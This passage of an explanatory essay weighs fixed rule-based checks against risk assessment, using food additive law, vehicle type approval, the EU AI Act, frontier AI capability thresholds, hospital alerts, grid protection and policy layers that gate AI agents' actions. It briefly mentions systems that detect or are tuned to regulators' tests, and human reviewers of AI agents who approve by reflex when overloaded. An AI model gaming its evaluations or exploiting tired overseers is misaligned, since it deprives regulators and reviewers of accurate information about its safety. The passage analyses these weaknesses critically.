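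A firm rule can also protect a regulator from pressure. If the law allows an exception for small risks, every manufacturer has a reason to hire experts who will find that its risk is small. Red No. 3 shows the limits of this protection. The FDA banned it from cosmetics in 1990 because of the same tumors in rats, yet the dye stayed legal in food for another 35 years. The clause dictated the FDA's decision but set no deadline, and the agency acted after consumer groups filed a petition.

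The clause can also be too lax. If none of the 50 rats in a study gets a tumor, the risk at that dose could still be as high as about 6%, which is the 95% upper bound from the same formula used for the shop's refunds. So an additive that passes hasn't been shown to be free of cancer risk.

### From a driving test to a safety case

Car regulators have traditionally relied on pass-or-fail physical tests, such as whether a headlight is bright enough or a car stops within the required distance. This method suits equipment that behaves the same way on the road as in the laboratory.

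Software weakened the assumption that a car's performance in a test predicts its performance on the road. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in some of its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The cars passed, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An automated driving system could also pass its tests and perform worse on the road, without any dishonesty, if its developers improved it mainly on the situations they knew regulators would test.

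The first UN regulation for cars that steer themselves in a motorway lane, adopted in 2020, included exact conditions. One covers a slower car that cuts in front. The automated car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than

v / 12 + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed in meters per second. If the other car is 10 m/s slower, this comes to about 1.18 seconds. The automated car must avoid a crash when it has 1.2 seconds but not necessarily when it has 1.1. As with the RSS distance rule, the formula is only as good as its assumptions, here about how quickly a car can react and how hard it can brake.

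A pass-or-fail formula works for one maneuver on one kind of road. A self-driving car in a city meets cyclists, roadworks, police officers directing traffic, and combinations of these. Nobody could write a formula for each, and a car that passed many separate tests might still fail when two situations occurred at once.

The UN regulations on automated driving adopted on June 24, 2026 rely less on pass-or-fail tests. A manufacturer must argue in a safety case, like the ones Waymo uses before its software releases, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Authorities examine the argument and the company's procedures for managing safety. They still run tests on tracks and public roads, but mainly to check the argument. The manufacturer must then monitor its cars in service and report safety problems, so approval doesn't depend only on what was known before the first car was sold.

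The Delaney Clause and Fukushima's tsunami limit could both remain unchanged for years after new evidence appeared. Monitoring addresses this weakness, but it reveals some dangers only after they have hurt people, and it depends on the manufacturer to recognize and report them.

A safety case can be worthless if the people who write it have already decided that the machine is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol plane caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft but missed the danger of leaking fuel reaching a very hot pipe. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave in 2009 found that they had treated the work as a paperwork exercise, because the Nimrod had flown for decades and everyone assumed it was safe. A rule that no fuel line may run close to an exposed hot pipe would have been harder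 to satisfy with paperwork.

### Bans and risk management in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses both kinds of rule. Article 5 contains non-compensatory rules, which ban certain practices whatever their benefits. For instance, except for medical or safety reasons, an employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, even if doing so would greatly increase productivity.

Some of the other bans are less clear-cut. The Act prohibits manipulative techniques that distort a person's behavior, but only if they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Whoever applies this condition has to do a small risk assessment, and two officials with the same facts could reach different answers.

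The Act permits "high-risk" systems but regulates how companies manage the danger. Software that ranks job applicants is generally high-risk. Under Article 9, its provider will have to identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both normal use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them. The provider must repeat this throughout the product's life, taking account of what happens after it goes on sale. It must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", and the remaining risk must be acceptable.

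The Act doesn't say what threshold is acceptable. The provider of the hiring software might decide that its error rate for women may exceed the rate for men by at most one percentage point, and another provider might choose three. Both would have set a threshold beforehand, and a regulator would have to judge whether each was suitable for the purpose.

A simpler condition often decides which rules apply. The Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The amount of computation is easy to count and hard to dispute, but it is a proxy for capability, and a developer with a more efficient method can produce an equally capable model below the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, and the developer of a model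 above it can argue that the model doesn't pose one.

Developers in this group can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Developers who follow it decide in advance how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable. For each serious risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over the model, they normally define a series of measurable tiers. The tiers must refer to the model's capabilities and may also use estimates of risk. At least one tier must be one that the model has not reached.

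The developer then has to leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that work less well than expected. It should go ahead with developing or releasing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If they aren't, it must take further measures, such as restricting or withdrawing the model.

Levy and Perl's complaint that AI frameworks don't define acceptable risk in numbers therefore still applies to the code. A common limit would prevent a developer from choosing a lenient one. But a precise limit might achieve little at present. The two assessors in the example disagreed by a factor of 1,000, so if the limit were 0.01 attacks a year, one would reject the model and the other would approve it by a wide margin.

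### Turning a risk limit into a test of ability

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a way around this problem. It distinguishes a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm, from a capability threshold, a level of ability that requires extra safeguards. Risk thresholds are closer to what people care about, but they depend on unreliable estimates, and capability is easier to test. The paper recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base most decisions on capability.

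Suppose a company will accept at most 0.001 extra biological attacks a year because of its model. If it expects two attempted attacks a year, the model may raise each attempt's chance of success by at most 0.05 percentage points. Suppose the company believes that every ten-point rise in novices' scores on a laboratory planning test adds 0.02 percentage points to the chance of success. Its capability threshold is then a 25-point rise in the test score. A model passes if it raises scores by less than that, and needs stronger safeguards if it raises them by more.

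The company can now test a model without estimating the number of attacks each time, but only because it used such an estimate to set the threshold. If there are really ten attempts a year, the limit should be a five-point rise, and a model that raises scores by 20 points would wrongly pass. The link between test scores and real attacks is even harder to establish. A capability threshold is a Boolean condition whose number depends on a risk estimate, like the 95% confidence condition for deleting the shop's records.

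They regarded this as a temporary compromise and thought companies could use risk estimates more directly as the estimates became more reliable. They also warned against relying on estimates too early, since a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to produce a low estimate.

Developers had already begun to move in this direction. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Most of the policies that followed used capability thresholds. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for instance, includes a threshold for models that could give meaningful help to novices trying to create known biological or chemical threats.

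In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against misuse for weapons. It hadn't established that the model had reached the threshold that required them, but it could no longer rule this out. OpenAI did the same two months later with an agent built into ChatGPT. Both companies treated an unknown as a violation, as a check that fails closed should, but they responded by adding safeguards rather than withholding release.

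An AI company can change its own safety thresholds more easily than a government can change a law. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The argument for this is that one company's restraint may achieve little if the danger already exists elsewhere. But a model that failed the requirements could then pass because of a competitor's release, even though its own ability to cause harm hasn't fallen.

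California turned part of this practice into law in September 2025. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic capabilities, and to describe how they assess and reduce the risks. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A developer must consider any "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to one in certain ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon. The law sets numerical thresholds for severity but leaves each developer to decide how unlikely a catastrophe has to be.

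## Choosing between the two, or combining them

A company can check some automated actions only for rule violations, assess the risk of others each time, and combine the two methods for the rest.

### Six questions about an action

The company can choose a method for each kind of action by asking these questions in order:

1. Can software reliably observe each violation? If so, a check works well. If a condition is only probably met, someone has to set a threshold based on the costs of each mistake.
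2. Does the list cover every serious hazard? This is plausible for an agent that can only pay refunds, but not for one that writes and runs its own programs. If hazards might be missing, the company needs a risk assessment to look for them.
3. Is there a limit to the harm that one permitted action can do? If the limit is low, the company can afford the check's mistakes. Otherwise it should estimate how likely the worst outcomes are.
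4. Is refusing cheap, with a safe fallback? If so, the company can refuse whenever it is in doubt. If a delay could hurt someone, it has to compare the harm from refusing with the harm from acting.
5. Is there a limit to the total harm from many permitted actions? A daily cap makes a check safer. Without one, the company needs a risk budget or running totals like RATION's.
6. Did anyone assess the risk when choosing the conditions? If so, the check is a quick way to apply the results. If not, the assessment should come first.

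The answers can offset one another. Gaps in the list are tolerable if each loss is small and the total has a cap, but not if one mistake could kill somebody. Here are the answers for three actions:

| Question | $20 refund | Order for two drugs that interact | Emergency shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can software observe violations? | Mostly | Yes, but not whether the patient needs both drugs | Not if a sensor is faulty |
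| Does the list cover the serious hazards? | Yes, the missing ones are small | No | No |
| Is there a limit to the harm? | Yes, $100 | No | No |
| Is refusing cheap and safe? | Yes | Usually | No |
| Is there a limit to the total? | Yes, a daily cap | No | No |
| Did anyone assess the risk first? | Yes | Only for typical patients | Engineers must |
| Best method | Check alone | Check, then a judgment about the patient | Simple rule taken from a risk assessment |

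### A small refund

Suppose the shop lets its agent pay up to 100 refunds a day without review, each for no more than $20. As before, paying a thief costs twice the refund plus $60 of staff time. One wrong refund can therefore cost at most $100, and a day of wrong refunds at most $10,000.

On an ordinary day the loss is much smaller. If 3% of claims are false and cost $20 each, and another 0.2% come from thieves and cost $100 each, the average loss is $0.80 per claim, or $80 a day for 100 claims. Even a perfect risk assessment of each claim could save no more than that. If an employee's review costs $5 per claim, reviewing all 100 would cost $500 a day.

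The shop should therefore use the check alone, even though its conditions don't catch false claims. The shop needed a rough risk assessment to reach this conclusion, but it doesn't have to repeat the assessment for every refund. It should repeat the assessment before raising the limit, because with a limit of $5,000 per refund, the worst day would cost about $1 million.

### A medication order

Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, can cause dangerous bleeding in patients who also take a common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Hospital software warns doctors who order both, but doctors see so many warnings that they often ignore them. Researchers in Philadelphia tried software that blocked the order unless the doctor certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

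Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, reports that doctors dropped the order after 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in a comparison group where a pharmacist intervened as usual. But the university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months because four patients who needed a drug had received it late, though none was harmed. The board had at first rejected the trial because the block seemed so certain to work that withholding it from the comparison group would be unethical.

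Most computerized prescribing alerts seem to help. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. In one exception, surgical infections rose after the introduction of an alert meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery.

An example with invented figures shows when an absolute block is too strict. Suppose doctors order both drugs for 100 patients, and taking them together gives each patient a 3% chance of serious harm. For 95 of the patients, waiting a day for another treatment carries a 0.1% chance of serious harm. For the other five, who have severe infections, waiting carries a 10% chance.

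| Rule | Expected number of patients seriously harmed |
|---|---|
| Allow every order | 3.0 |
| Block every order | 0.6 |
| Block all but the five urgent orders | 0.25 |

Allowing exceptions is best only if the person who grants them is strict. A pharmacist who let all five urgent orders through would have to stop at least 87% of the others to do better than the absolute block. If the pharmacist stopped only 13.5% of all the orders, the rate in the trial's comparison group, about 2.6 patients would be seriously harmed.

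### An emergency shutdown

For most actions, refusing is the safe default. An emergency shutdown is different because the disaster may happen if nobody acts.

Suppose an agent at a chemical plant proposes a shutdown because a sensor shows dangerously high pressure. An explosion would cost $100 million and a shutdown costs $200,000. If there is a 1% chance that the plant will explode unless it shuts down, continuing has an expected loss of $1 million, so the agent should shut it down, as it should whenever the chance is above 0.2%. A check that required a second sensor to confirm the reading would block the shutdown if that sensor were broken, and the plant would keep running.

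There is no time for a full risk assessment during an emergency, so engineers should do it beforehand and turn the result into a simple rule, such as shutting the plant down without waiting for approval if either sensor passes a certain limit. The limit shouldn't be so low that false alarms are common, because restarting a plant has its own dangers.

A shutdown that protects one machine can also endanger a larger system. On April 28, 2025, Spain and Portugal lost all power after a cascade of failures that lasted about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Power Magazine reports that some generators had disconnected too early because their owners had set the high-voltage protection to trip below the required limits. Some also disconnected instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

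The investigators blamed a wider failure to manage voltage, of which these settings were only one part. The official limits also left little room for error. Spain let its main grid reach 435 kilovolts for short periods, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age, so the grid and a generator could both comply with the rules with no margin between them. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, concluded that local developments can affect the whole system.

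An owner who considers only the generator will therefore choose the wrong limit. If disconnecting prevents $1 million of damage to the machine but adds a 1% chance of a $1 billion blackout, it does $9 million more harm than good on average.

### The cost of stopping to ask

Many checks send doubtful cases to a person instead of refusing them. This is cheap only while somebody is free to answer.

On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across nearly a third of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution in its early days. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge of requests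 created a backlog, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

In a filing to California's regulators, Waymo (2026) counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more among the 829 cars that had been in the area. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so it isn't clear how many came from the confirmations.

The city described the harm in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). A stopped Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The city acknowledged that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Waymo has since begun sending its cars data on which areas have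 lost power, so that they request confirmation less often.

Queues like this can form quickly and take a long time to clear. Suppose the shop's employees can review 60 refunds an hour and usually receive 40. Then the ledger fails and nobody can tell which orders the shop has already refunded, so the check sends all 160 refunds an hour to review. The queue grows by 100 an hour. After three hours, 300 customers are waiting and a new customer will wait five hours. Once the ledger works again, the queue shrinks by only 20 an hour, so it takes another 15 hours to clear.

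Reviewers may also become less careful when they get too many requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when overloaded reviewers start to trust the system or approve by reflex. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes more mistakes as the work piles up. Sending this reviewer every action let more dangerous actions through than sending only some. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so it is more a warning about a possible problem than a measurement of how real reviewers perform.

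*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing code written by AI agents approved more of it over time and wrote 28% fewer comments. The reviewers may have had good reason to trust the agents more, but according to the paper, habit is a better explanation.

While the ledger is down, the shop should therefore pay small refunds automatically and save its reviewers' time for large ones. If 5% of the customers who ask for a $20 refund have already received it, paying every such claim would lose the shop an average of $1 per claim, while turning away an honest customer costs $25. Paying automatically breaks the rule about failing closed, and it makes sense only because the losses are small.

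### When every option violates a condition

Sometimes a check rejects every option, including doing nothing. Suppose the shop puts a second agent in charge of its website's security and forbids it to leave a known data leak open, lock customers out without notice, or close the website without a manager's approval.

At 3 a.m. the agent finds signs that a thief is copying customer records. It estimates a 90% chance that the leak is real, and no manager will be available for two hours. By then the thief could take 10,000 records, costing the shop $20 each. Closing the website for two hours would lose $10,000 in sales. Resetting every password would cost $30,000 in complaints and extra work and have a 70% chance of stopping the thief.

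| Option | Condition it violates | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a manager | Never leave a known leak open | $180,000 |
| Reset every password | Never lock customers out without notice | $84,000 |
| Close the website | Never close it without approval | $10,000 |

The check can't guide the choice because each option violates one condition. If the software therefore blocks every command, the effect is the same as waiting, which is the worst option. Closing the website has the lowest expected loss. The estimates can be rough, since closing is better than waiting as long as the chance of a real leak is above 5%.

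The shop could instead rank its conditions in advance and put data leaks first. That would give the right answer here, but not if the thief could reach only ten records, because waiting would then cost at most $200 and closing the website would still cost $10,000. A fixed ranking works only if violating a higher-ranked condition always does more harm than violating a lower-ranked one.

### Conditions first, then a limit on risk

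One way to combine the methods is to keep the conditions and add a limit on risk. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an action may go ahead only if it meets every condition and its estimated risk is no higher than a set ceiling. The agent then chooses the most useful of the permitted actions. For example, a shop's agent could not refund $10 to someone the law forbids the shop to pay, however low the risk. It also could not make a $5,000 refund that met every condition if the estimated risk was above the ceiling.

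The estimated risk is an expected loss that counts only the share of each danger remaining after safeguards. For example, suppose an action has a 2% chance of causing a $50,000 data leak, and two safeguards stop 80% and 50% of leaks. The remaining risk is

0.02 × $50,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 = $100.

This multiplication assumes that the safeguards fail independently, which was the mistake in the shop's first estimate for its check and reviewer.

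Tripathi and colleagues prove that an action that breaks a rule is never approved, however low its risk, but this follows directly from requiring actions to pass both tests. Their theorems about combining policies are more useful. Suppose an agent can issue refunds and send emails, and has $500 left to spend. It calls a second agent that can issue refunds and close accounts, with a $200 limit. While working for the first agent, the second may only issue refunds, up to $200. The theorems show that combining policies this way never adds authority, and never adds a restriction that neither policy required.

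The proofs assume that the system has the right facts. Tripathi and colleagues make this explicit:

P(unsafe action allowed) ≤ P(facts wrong) + P(unsafe action allowed, given correct facts).

The theorems help only with the last term. If the ledger is wrong 1% of the time, even perfect software could allow unsafe actions up to 1% of the time. The theorems also can't show that the conditions are right or that the ceiling is at the right level.

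In a test with 842 unsafe events, the system blocked, restricted or held 798. A simpler system that checked only users' roles and a list of allowed tools caught 565. The new system also interfered with more of the 1,094 safe events (46, compared with 23), and fewer tasks were completed (86.9%, compared with 90.7%). Tripathi and colleagues attribute the 44 missed events to wrong or missing facts, such as mislabeled documents.

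They ran the test on their own set of cases, so the results may not carry over to other companies. The two systems also differed in many ways at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much the risk ceiling contributed.

### Limits on probability and on the worst losses

Another design puts the probabilities into the conditions themselves. Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, proposes simulating a way of making decisions many times and permitting it only if

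P(violation) ≤ ε and CVaR ≤ κ.

The company chooses both limits, ε and κ. CVaR (conditional value at risk), a measure from finance, is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. The system then picks the permitted option with the highest expected benefit.

The second limit matters because violations can be equally likely but very different in severity. Suppose the shop's agent wants to update a price list and move customer records to a new database. Each action has a 2% chance of violating a condition, and costs nothing if it goes well:

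| Action | Chance of violation | Loss from a violation | Expected loss | Average loss in the worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update the price list | 2% | $500 | $10 | $200 |
| Move the records | 2% | $50,000 | $1,000 | $20,000 |

For the price list, the worst 5% of cases are the 2% that lose $500 and another 3% that lose nothing, so the average loss in those cases (the CVaR) is $200. A 3% limit on the probability of a violation would permit both actions. Adding a CVaR limit of $1,000 would block the other action but still permit the price list.

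CVaR also differs from expected loss. If the shop could pay a contractor $1,000 to move the records with no risk, the expected loss would still be $1,000, but the average loss in the worst 5% of cases would fall to $1,000. A shop that couldn't survive a $50,000 loss should hire the contractor.

An action can stay within a CVaR limit and still risk a disaster, because CVaR is also an average. An action with a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $10 million has a CVaR at 5% of $20,000, the same as moving the records. An organization worried about such a loss would have to average over a much smaller share of cases than the worst 5%.

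Duffey tested the idea on a simple simulated world that has a 2% chance of turning permanently bad at each of 20 steps. An aggressive strategy earns slightly more than a cautious one while times are good, but takes a large extra loss when they turn bad. A violation means finishing with a total of −40 or less. These are the results from 200,000 runs of each strategy:

| Strategy | Average result | Chance of violation | Average loss in the worst 5% of runs |
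|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 8.75 | 7.8% | 47.4 |
| Cautious | 8.87 | 2.0% | 37.6 |

The violation rates are easy to confirm by hand. The cautious strategy reaches −40 only if the world turns bad at the first step, which has a 2% chance. The aggressive strategy reaches −40 if the world turns bad within the first four steps, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%.

The simulation shows that two strategies with similar averages can have very different risks. It doesn't show that the limits improve decisions, because the cautious strategy also has the better average, so comparing expected values would lead to the same choice. Duffey describes another case in which the limits reverse the choice but gives no figures for it.

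Duffey acknowledges that every result depends on the chosen scenarios. He also acknowledges that the limits are an institution's decision, not a fact about what is safe. If no option passes, the system asks a person or does nothing, and Duffey's example assumes that neither can lead to a catastrophe. The shop's data leak and the chemical plant show how that assumption can fail.

### Weighing arguments by safety margin

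Canada's nuclear regulator relies less on mathematics and more on judgment to combine the two methods. In *Blending deterministic and probabilistic arguments in the regulatory decision making*, Hessel (2010) explains that deterministic analysis is the main way to show that a plant can handle the accidents in its design basis, and probabilistic analysis the main way to show that it meets the regulator's safety goals, including for accidents outside the design basis.

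When a plant's owner proposes a change, such as a new maintenance schedule, the regulator's specialists review both kinds of argument. The plant must still comply with the regulations and its license, and keep several layers of protection and sufficient safety margins. The specialists then compare the estimated risk after the change with the safety goals, and use the gap to decide how much weight to give each kind of argument.

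Hessel gives no formula for this, but the reasoning is presumably that a large gap leaves room for errors in the estimate. Suppose the goal is no more than one serious accident in 100,000 years, and two plants want to test a pump less often:

| Plant | Estimated risk after the change | Risk if the estimate is three times too low |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 1,000,000 a year | 1 in 333,000 a year |
| B | 1 in 110,000 a year | 1 in 37,000 a year |

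Both estimates meet the goal, but only plant A would still meet it if the analysts were wrong by a factor of three. The regulator can therefore rely more on the probabilistic argument for plant A. For plant B, it should seek stronger deterministic evidence, such as proof that a second pump could do the same job.

Hessel calls this approach "risk-informed", as opposed to a "risk-based" one that applies the estimate rigidly. It is more flexible than a fixed ceiling, and like the American Part 53 it keeps deterministic requirements alongside the estimate. But it depends on the reviewers' judgment, and Hessel gives no evidence of how well past decisions turned out. The margin also protects only against errors smaller than itself. Plant A's tenfold margin would cover the shop's fourfold error from the shared ledger, but not an error as large as NASA management's.
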